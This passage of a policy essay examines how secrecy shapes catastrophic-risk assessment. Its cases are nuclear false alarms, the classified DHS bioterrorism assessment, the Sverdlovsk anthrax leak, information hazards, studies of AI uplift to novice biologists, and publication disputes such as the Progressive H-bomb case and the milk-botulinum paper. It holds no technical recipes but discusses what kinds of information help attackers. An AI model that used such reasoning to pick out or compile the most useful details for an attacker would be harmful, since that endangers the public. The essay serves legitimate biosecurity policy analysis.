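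The assessor also needs the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. Suppose experts put it somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Then:

yearly chance of launch = false alarms per year × P(launch, given a false alarm)

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms that the public knows about | 100% | 20% | – |
| False alarms per year | 0.075 | 0.375 | 5 |
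| Chance that a false alarm leads to launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Yearly chance of launch | 0.0075% (about 1 in 13,000) | 0.375% (about 1 in 270) | 50 |

If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of a mistaken launch over 40 years would be about 0.3% on the lowest estimate and about 14% on the highest. A government might reasonably treat the lower figure as a remote danger, but hardly the higher one.

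The chance that an alarm leads to launch contributes more to this uncertainty than the number of alarms does. If an assessor knew that chance exactly, the highest estimate would be 5 times the lowest, compared with 10 times if the assessor knew the exact number of alarms instead. In principle, then, the most useful secrets for an assessor concern what happens after an alarm: how quickly officers recognise the mistake, whom they tell, and what their orders allow them to do.

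In practice, no government knows the exact chance that an alarm will lead to a launch. Past alarms are not enough to determine it either, since none of them led to one. Even if the chance were as high as 1 in 100, the probability of getting through 15 alarms without a launch would be 86% (0.99^15). Secret records of how officers handled each alarm would help experts judge how close it came to disaster. But to improve the estimate more than a complete count of alarms would, those records would have to narrow the experts' range for the chance of launch from a factor of 10 to less than a factor of 2, which seems a lot to expect.

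A count is less valuable in theory but much easier to obtain, because a government could establish it from its own archives and release it. An assessor would need one from each nuclear-armed state and would also have to consider whether the alarms that stayed secret were like those that became public. If the most serious alarms are the most likely to leak, the secret ones add less to the risk than the same number of public ones would. Timing also matters, because an alarm is more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet year.

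### The numbers missing from a bioterrorism assessment

For bioterrorism, the US government did produce a numerical assessment, but it was classified. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, and the contractor Battelle completed the first assessment in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by the risk each posed in terrorists' hands. Experts estimated the probability of each stage of an attack, and analysts combined these probabilities with computer-modeled estimates of the deaths that would follow.

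DHS asked the National Research Council, which carries out the National Academies' studies, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) described mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated models, and more basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. The reviewers had access to the classified assessment, and their findings show how much can be missing even from a secret estimate.

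The most obvious omission was the size of the risk. DHS reported each agent's share of the total risk instead of the number of deaths to expect from it. A hypothetical agent with 60% of the total would have the same share whether bioterrorism killed an average of 10 people a year or 10,000. The assessment did not give the total, so the reviewers could not calculate the expected deaths or check how DHS had converted them into shares. In their chapter on the model, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the reviewers guess that DHS may have wanted to soften some stark numbers. The chapter's public readers saw even less, because its illustration of the main result used fictitious data.

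DHS (2008) replied that it had told the committee how it calculated the shares, that White House officials had wanted relative risks, and that removing the conversion was a "push of a button" change. This fairly answers the charge that the conversion ruined the analysis, since the absolute figures still existed, but it does not help readers who never received them. A ranking can help a government decide which biological agent to prepare for first, but not how much to spend on bioterrorism instead of influenza or nuclear security. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made much the same complaint about the department's process, and added that the process seemed to give little consideration to what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities.

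Reporting only each agent's share of the total risk also hid an error. DHS admitted that it had miscalculated how many attacks a group would carry out before being stopped. The department said this did not affect its published ranking, because the error canceled out when analysts divided each agent's risk by the total. DHS estimated that the error would have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two, and said the committee's draft had put the effect at about a factor of ten. An assessment can therefore rank threats correctly while getting the overall danger badly wrong, and someone who sees only the ranking will not know.

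DHS disputed the other alleged mathematical errors, which it considered misunderstandings of its analysts' work. An outsider would need the technical appendices, which DHS said ran to almost 1,800 pages, to settle most of these disagreements.

### Whether the model let attackers adapt

The reviewers' most fundamental objection was to how the assessment represented terrorists' choices. Experts gave each choice a probability in advance, much as an engineer might estimate the chance that a pump will fail. Because these probabilities were fixed, they left out terrorists' adaptation to defences, which Aven and Guikema later emphasised.

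Suppose experts think an attacker has a 70% chance of choosing one disease and a 30% chance of choosing another, and the government then stockpiles an effective treatment for the first. A model that keeps those probabilities fixed will show the stockpile preventing most of the expected deaths, but the stockpile may prevent very few if the attacker switches to the second disease. The committee wanted models that would calculate the attacker's best choice after each change in the defences.

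Five members of the committee set out its case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that if analysts had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in this way, they would have multiplied several small probabilities together and dismissed the risk. The comparison is a little unfair, because a risk assessment is supposed to add up all the possible attacks, and many unlikely attacks can together make a large risk. The argument about switching is better, because the assessment was meant to help the government choose its defences.

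DHS answered that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions. It also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed terrorists would know which attack would do the most damage, when even the government could not always predict this. A more realistic model would need data on what terrorists believed they could achieve, which DHS did not have.

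In a letter that DHS published with its reply, two risk analysts reported polling seven experts. Five agreed that methods like the department's were useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods. However, the experts may not have known the classified assessment, so they answered about the methods in general. The two analysts conceded that a government must re-estimate the probabilities whenever it introduces a new defence.

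That concession means the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Experts' probabilities can describe the threat at one moment, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a new defence unless somebody keeps revising them. The committee was right about this weakness, but its draft probably went too far in calling the whole approach the "wrong framework".

The argument about complexity was less conclusive. The committee said that the disease models needed inputs for which nobody had data, so the results looked more precise than they were. DHS responded that the committee had examined the wrong model, one proposed for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 version had used that type of model for only 6 of the 28 agents, and DHS said it had drawn the inputs from more than 2,800 articles. Those articles may not have contained the right measurements, though, and the public could not check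 the inputs against the literature.

### A security review of the critics

Because the reviewers had read classified material, the National Research Council could not publish their conclusions until DHS had checked the draft for information that should stay secret. DHS received the draft in January 2008. Under the department's rules, the people who had produced the technical content checked the draft first, followed by security officials and senior leaders.

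This order makes sense because the people who wrote a classified document usually know best which details are sensitive. But it also meant that the people whose work the draft criticised were the first to check it for secrets. During the review, they also concluded that the draft was unfair, and DHS sent the National Academies a long technical rebuttal along with the results of the security check. DHS said it wanted to give the committee a chance to correct its mistakes.

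There is no sign that DHS used the review to remove criticism. The draft contained the committee's harshest recommendation, that the government should not base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed it, and the committee kept that verdict. DHS also declassified parts of the assessment so that the committee could publish them, and posted the committee's report on its website along with its own objections. But a reader of the public report could not have told whether a passage was cut for security or to avoid embarrassment. The procedure worked tolerably well here because both sides were fairly open, but it would offer little protection if an agency were not.

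Secrecy also made the committee's change of mind hard to judge. Its early 2007 interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had received the full 2006 assessment only after issuing that report, and had found deeper problems in it. DHS said its security records showed that copies went to the committee's chair and another member in October 2006. Both accounts could be partly true if two members had the document and the rest had not yet studied it.

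Outside reviewers could not resolve such disputes. The National Academies send their reports to independent experts before publication, but DHS pointed out that these experts had not been able to read the classified assessment. They had to rely on the committee's description, which DHS considered inaccurate. The objection was reasonable, but it applied equally to DHS's rebuttal, because no one could check either description without access to the assessment, which DHS controlled.

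In October 2008 DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, leaving the department to decide which ones qualified. It said its 2008 assessment already included wider economic effects and other improvements. Parnell and his co-authors replied that none of the changes would alter the committee's judgement of the method.

The 2024 nuclear study later looked at the same programme, which by then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. Its committee thought the department's method appeared to meet at least some standards of good practice. The committee had no opportunity to verify the department's statement that suitable experts checked the results, and it could not tell how the government used the results.

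The membership list in the National Academies' 2024 edition also shows how small this field is. Parnell and Alyson Wilson, two of the critics from 2008, sat on the nuclear committee with Vicki Bier, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Henry Willis, three of the experts the department's analysts had polled. Their earlier disagreement probably made them useful colleagues. But if governments keep consulting the same few specialists, a mistake those specialists share may survive every review.

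### What outsiders got wrong about Sverdlovsk

A state that conceals evidence can also replace it with a false explanation. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

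An assessor's view of biological risk would depend heavily on which explanation was true. Contaminated meat would indicate a failure of food safety, while an escape from a military laboratory would suggest that the Soviet Union was still working on biological weapons four years after the treaty banning them took effect. An escape would also show that an accident at such a laboratory could kill dozens of people in the surrounding city.

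The Soviet explanation was believable, because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can become infected by eating meat from a sick animal. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented their account to American scientists. One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he found the account plausible. He and others also had some reason to doubt their own government, which in 1981 had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the supposed residue, known as yellow rain, was largely bee droppings.

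The evidence that could have settled the question was in Sverdlovsk. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and their colleagues published an analysis of 42 victims. Damage to the victims' chests showed that they had inhaled the spores, which contaminated meat could not easily explain.

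By then Meselson had taken a team to the city to investigate. Jeanne Guillemin, an American sociologist, interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each victim had lived and worked. When the team marked these places on a map, most fell in a narrow zone stretching from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people began to fall ill.

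Meselson, Guillemin and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that an escape from the military site had caused the outbreak. Their case was persuasive because the autopsies, the map, the animal deaths and the weather records all supported the same explanation. Bad meat could have been sold anywhere in the city, so it would not explain why people fell ill along the path of the wind.

US intelligence agencies had therefore been right about the basic cause when many outside scientists were wrong, which is an argument for using secret evidence. But outsiders could not inspect the agencies' evidence in the 1980s, and after yellow rain they would have been unwise to accept it on trust. The later fieldwork convinced people because the investigators published their evidence and explained how they had collected it.

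The investigation also came 13 years after the outbreak, and it was possible only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and two pathologists had taken a personal risk by keeping their samples. President Boris Yeltsin made the investigators' work easier by publicly blaming the military in 1992. Without the samples, the team would have had a much weaker case. Missing early samples and records have also hampered inquiries into the origin of COVID-19.

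The team could not examine the military compound or its records, so it could not establish the source term (the amount and kind of material released into the air). Published estimates of the amount differ enormously. The fieldwork also revealed little about the rest of the Soviet weapons programme. Outsiders learned how large it was mainly from programme scientists who defected.

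## How a published risk pathway could help an attacker

An assessor who obtains good evidence still has to decide how much of it to publish. A detailed risk pathway can help health officials find a step at which to stop an attack, but it can also help an attacker find unguarded steps.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A risk assessor has to consider idea and template hazards as well as data and attention hazards.

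| Type | What creates the risk | How it could arise in a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data | Printing a measurement that an attacker lacks |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | Describing a kind of attack that few people had considered |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already known | Naming one published method as the most dangerous |
| Template hazard | An example that others can copy | Recounting how an earlier group organised its work |

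An editor can usually spot and delete a data hazard, but an idea hazard is harder to remove because just knowing that something works can save a capable team years of doubt. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who directed the US atomic bomb project. Groves testified in 1945 that the world's physicists had learned more from the fact "that the thing went off" than they could have from anything else.

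Attention hazards arise because an attacker has many possible ways to cause harm, most of which would fail. Bostrom points out that defenders who correctly identify their greatest weaknesses have done much of the attacker's searching. Lewis and colleagues cite two historical examples. Japan took the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using biological weapons, as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful. Al-Qaeda began its own biological programme after seeing how much bioterrorism worried the United States. Neither the treaty nor the American warnings contained instructions, so removing technical detail would not have helped. Trying to hide an idea can also backfire, since an adversary who notices may infer that it is valuable.

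A history of how a weapons programme recruited its staff and divided the work might give a new group a template, even if the history contained no technical data. This may be the hardest kind of hazard to judge, because investigators can use the same history to learn what to look for.

### How a synthesis of public facts becomes hazardous

A report that draws only on published papers can still save an attacker work. It selects a few relevant findings from thousands, ranks the dangers, and connects results from fields whose specialists seldom read one another's work.

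A panel that publishes a list of the ideas that worry it most can help an attacker, even if it reveals no new facts about them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker could find 200 published ideas for causing an epidemic, of which 5 would work. An attacker who picked one at random would have a 2.5% chance of choosing one that works. If the panel listed 10 ideas and 4 of them would work, a random pick from the list would have a 40% chance. Real attackers do not choose at random, so the gain would be smaller for experts than for beginners.

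Lewis and colleagues compare the information an attacker needs to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. An assessor therefore cannot judge a sentence by itself, because its hazard depends on what others have published and may grow when they publish more.

The US government has treated a list of public sources as hazardous. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, a few physicists with no access to secrets designed a nuclear weapon from published sources. When the Energy Department released part of the study's report in 1995, it withheld the entire list of publications the physicists read. Every publication on the list was unclassified, so the department was protecting the physicists' selection of sources.

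That decision shows that officials take compilation hazards seriously, but not that the list would have helped anyone. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, thinks the reviewers probably removed too much from a companion report. The reviewers seem to have cut a discussion of one of the physicists' choices that the department had already released elsewhere.

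Defenders need the same selection and ranking of dangers that would help an attacker. An unranked list of 200 dangers would be of little help to a government deciding which vaccine to fund first.

### A rule for deciding what to publish

An assessor can weigh the help to defenders against the help to attackers by comparing expected harms. The rule is to publish a detail if

expected harm prevented > added P(attack) × harm from the attack

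Suppose publishing a detail would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. This would add 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that the yearly chance of such an attack is already 1 in 1,000, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the detail prompted defences that cut this existing risk by 2%, it would prevent 200 expected deaths a year, and the assessor should publish it. If the defences cut the risk by only 0.5%, it would prevent 50, and the assessor should leave the detail out. At a cut of 1%, the expected deaths prevented would equal those added.

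The figure of 10 million does not affect this verdict because it appears on both sides of the comparison, so an assessor can apply the rule without knowing how many people an attack would kill, as long as the detail would not make the attack deadlier.

The rule works best when applied to one detail at a time. Suppose a full report would prevent 200 expected deaths and cause 100, while a version without its most specific paragraph would prevent 190 and cause 5. The full report passes the rule, but that paragraph fails it, because including it would prevent only 10 more expected deaths and cause 95 more.

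Nobody knows the real inputs nearly this well. If the added chance of attack could equally be 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is the average of 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, or 370. Publishing a detail that would save 200 lives would then be expected to do more harm than good, although the middle estimate has not changed. This supports the advice of Lewis and colleagues that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. But the same arithmetic raises the expected benefit if that is equally uncertain, so uncertainty favors caution only when the assessor knows less about the harm than about the benefit. This is probably the usual case, since assessors can ask health officials what they would do with a detail but cannot ask attackers.

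Because publication cannot be reversed, it may also be worth withholding a detail until there is better evidence. Suppose the defences are equally likely to cut the risk by 2% or by 0.5%, and a year's research would show which. Publishing now would prevent an average of 125 expected deaths a year and cause 100, saving a net 250 lives over ten years. An assessor who waited would save no lives in the first year, but could then publish only if the research showed the larger cut. That gives an even chance of saving a net 100 lives a year, or an expected 450 over the remaining nine years. Waiting loses its advantage if nobody is doing the research, or if someone else is about to publish the detail anyway.

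Judging details one by one also leaves out the effect of repeated withholding on science. Bostrom describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of reporting the truth. He thinks this may be the best reason for an uncompromising policy of openness. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people gain status from access to secrets, which gives outsiders another reason to doubt a decision to withhold.

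### When one team's mistake is enough

Several teams may hold the same finding, and any one of them can release it. Suppose release would do more harm than good, and each of five teams has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With 20 teams, it would be 88%.

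Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even when every team cares only about the common good, because the team most optimistic about release decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

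The 41% figure depends on the teams making their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and attend the same conferences tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five always agreed, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10%.

Giving every team a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of five independent teams had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, useful information would stay hidden 41% of the time. A majority vote does better, because the chance that at least three of the five teams make the same mistake is under 1%. But teams can vote only if they know about one another, and each additional person who learns of a hazardous finding might release it.

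Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which a team gives weight to the group's view rather than acting on its own judgement alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, history does not clearly support the principle. People who ignored their colleagues' disapproval have exposed dangers as well as created them. The objection is reasonable for most of science, where others can correct a mistaken publication. It is less persuasive for a finding that could help someone start a pandemic, because a later correction would not undo the harm.

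### Advice from biologists

For hazardous biological information, Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before the scientific work begins, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

A public argument over a finished paper draws attention to its contents and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. A panel writing a risk assessment could avoid some of these arguments by deciding at the start which details it does not need to collect.

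How much a published detail helps an attacker depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they have probably found the easy facts already, so publishing those facts adds little risk and may help defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, most of them might miss even an easy fact unless someone publishes it. A detail is also more hazardous if it can replace something attackers are short of, such as money or equipment.

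Whether to disclose a finding also depends on how much harm its worst misuse could do. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure of the supposedly new botulinum toxin, because its worst plausible use was terrorism rather than global catastrophe. They want a stronger case for disclosing the mousepox result, since a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

Their advice on disclosure includes checking who gets access, not drawing attention to possible misuse, and writing in jargon that only professionals can easily follow. In the dispute over H5N1 influenza, they count nature as a possible bad actor, because secrecy could make a dangerous natural strain harder to monitor. They admit that each of their methods has drawbacks. Jargon seems the least suitable for an open assessment, because it keeps out members of the public who want to check the reasoning, and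 an attacker can now ask a chatbot to explain it.

### Whether attackers lack information or skill

The case for withholding details assumes that attackers lack information. If they mainly lack skill or materials, a published pathway adds little to the chance of an attack, so the publication rule will favour openness much more often.

Much scientific skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents. They argued in 1995 that weapons design relies so heavily on tacit knowledge that the skill could fade if designers stopped practising. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory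 at Los Alamos, because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

Weapons programmes that had written knowledge from earlier ones still faced failures and delays. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 and gave its designers all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, partly because they were trying new designs. The Soviet Union obtained plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to build the necessary industry and learn the processes. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a secret programme, but will make it slower, costlier and more likely to fail in its early stages.

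Biologists depend on tacit knowledge too. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, interviewed scientists who had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and found that their success depended on hands-on skill their paper did not convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that management mattered as much as expertise. Programmes did better when specialists could work together and teach one another, which strict internal secrecy made difficult.

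The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of failure with biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money and some trained scientists, and it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. These attacks caused no known deaths, and the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The group then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Lack of skill may not have been the only obstacle to its biological attacks, because better information might also have prevented some of the group's mistakes.

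The Nth Country Experiment is the usual evidence that written information can replace experience. In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined later, and one of the first two left. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, to avoid giving hints through facial expressions. After about three person-years of work, the team produced a design that a 1967 State Department notice called "workable".

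Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment proved so much. In the passages the government has released, the laboratory's evaluators said their own calculations disagreed with the team's, and that the team's confidence in the size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. The best evidence of success he found was a participant's recollection that a senior colleague praised the design after the final briefing. The records released in 2025 add official statements that the experiment succeeded, but the detailed evaluation remains secret.

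The design might have worked, but the physicists were in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs and did not have to build anything. Burr considers access to nuclear material a bigger obstacle than design. Lewis and colleagues think that, even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like organisations could make nuclear weapons. For nuclear terrorism, then, a report that revealed weak protection around existing material would probably do more harm than one that discussed weapon design in general terms. In biology, where materials are often easier to obtain, information and skill matter more.

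### How far AI reduces the need for skill

AI chatbots have made it easier to test how far written advice can replace practical skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best from them. But none of the tasks involved hands-on laboratory work.

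Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. A randomly chosen half had access to leading AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

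The trial does not rule out a useful benefit from AI. So few people finished that the researchers calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills can be conveyed by demonstration but not by text.

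*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gave a different explanation for the low completion rate, based on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

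The 41% may overstate novices' ability, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge will keep novices from succeeding. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. People can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial supports the claim about basic techniques. In it, 55% of the people without AI succeeded at growing living cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult. Jia and her co-authors also think that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. That claim is much harder to verify, and evidence that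 settled it would be hazardous to publish.

AI models have also not mastered expert judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents understood the earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had much of the knowledge they needed. The test may understate their ability, since a laboratory's choice is not always the only good one. But working scientists report a similar gap. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory (described in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

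Better AI affects the publication rule in two ways. If a model can already find and connect the public sources, publishing the same synthesis adds less to the chance of an attack. But if a model can also coach a beginner through the practical work, more people can use whatever the panel publishes. An assessor who releases a detail because few people have the skill to misuse it is therefore assuming that the skill will stay rare for as long as the detail is useful.

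## Disputes over whether to publish

Nobody deciding whether to publish hazardous work has had good numbers to use in the publication rule. Editors, officials and scientists have instead argued from what they could see of the hazard, and their interests often influenced what they saw. Four of their disputes concerned a magazine article, a risk analysis, a pair of laboratory studies and a warning about an organism that does not yet exist.

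### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. For six months he studied public sources, visited weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed people who worked there. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy protected very little while keeping citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

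The editors sent a draft to the department, where officials decided it contained Restricted Data. US law treats such data as secret even when a private citizen works it out. *The H-Bomb Case* records that the government offered to rewrite the article without the data and that the magazine refused. The government then asked a court to stop publication, a step US officials did not take in the later disputes. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and replaced it later that month with a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

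The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. A physicist from a government laboratory swore that a competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article. The government replied that some of the concepts had never been made public. It also argued that even public facts could cause irreparable harm "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", an argument that would apply to many risk assessments.

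Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, mostly accepted the government's case. He thought the article could save a medium-sized country from pursuing "blind alleys", although he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. He doubted that the information was as easy to find as the magazine said, because only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first successful American test. He also credited Morland with skill in picking out the relevant facts.

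Warren's main reason was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it leaves out the probability of each outcome. Taken alone, it would justify suppressing an article that had a one in a billion chance of contributing to a war. Warren made a better argument when he said that citizens didn't need the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

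The court heard the most sensitive evidence in private. Morland and the editors could not attend because they had refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had heard. Warren rejected a suggestion that he appoint a panel of experts because he expected it only to add to the conflicting opinions he had already received.

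The information became public anyway. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had worked out, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case because there was not much left to protect. The Seventh Circuit appeals court's entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), shows the dismissal on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared the next month. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but its authority is limited because a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

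The lawsuit probably made the article more hazardous. Without it, a foreign weapons designer would have seen only an amateur's theory in a magazine with about 40,000 readers. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed that the theory was broadly right, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. A risk panel could cause a smaller version of this problem by asking a government to check its draft. If the government asks for three deletions and anyone leaks the list, readers will know which three of the panel's inferences were correct.

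The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court. It also predicted that recombinant DNA, then a new way of combining genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that scientists should not publish, while raising policy questions that the public needed to discuss.

### The milk-supply paper

The biological dispute closest to a panel's situation began in 2005, over a risk assessment that two outsiders had written from unclassified sources. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. They estimated that an attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people and concluded that the government's voluntary safety guidelines were inadequate. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper in late May.

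Stewart Simonson, the assistant secretary responsible for emergency preparedness at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the academy not to publish the paper. In his letter, he called it a "road map for terrorists", as quoted in *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* in the trade magazine Progressive Grocer. He had no court order, so the decision remained with the academy. The journal postponed publication while it considered his objection. By then Wein had described the scenario in *The New York Times* and scientists were passing around copies of the paper, so it was too late to hide the idea, though withholding the paper could have kept some details from a wider audience.

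HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* reports that a department spokesman also said the department, rather than the academy, would have to deal with the consequences if publication led to an attack. That is a fair warning about editors' incentives, but the department had its own interest in the matter because it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose guidelines the paper criticised. There is no evidence that this motivated the objection, but an agency in that position is poorly placed to decide alone what its critics may publish.

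Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision to publish in an editorial that Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length. He thought defenders would gain more than attackers, who could already find all the critical information with a simple web search. An inventor trying to improve the tests for toxin in milk, for example, would need to know how fast and sensitive a useful test had to be. He also argued that if only government contractors did such calculations, in secret, the government might badly overestimate or underestimate a danger. Some scientists were already preparing to challenge the paper's conclusions, which he considered a reason to publish it.

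The argument about web searches is the weakest of these. It addresses the worry that the paper contained secret data, but not the worry that Wein and Liu had selected and combined the relevant facts, as the government had said Morland did. Alberts's argument about secret calculations is much stronger, given what reviewers later found in the Department of Homeland Security's classified bioterrorism assessment.

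*Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal published the paper at the end of June without substantive changes. The journal had given it the special security review that many journals promised in 2003 for research open to misuse. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the dispute showed this promise was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines for judging such risks.

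Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, doubted that Wein and Liu were right about the danger, as much of the public argument assumed. In the National Academies Press' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, he disputed their assumptions about how easily terrorists could obtain and use the toxin, and complained of "gross exaggeration" in the wider debate on bioterrorism. In the same volume, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association challenged their assumption about how well pasteurisation protects milk. Wein had relied on experiments with other foods. Detlefsen reported that tests on milk itself, by government scientists in the 1950s and by others more recently, had found pasteurisation much more protective. Neither study was public, so Wein could not have used them.

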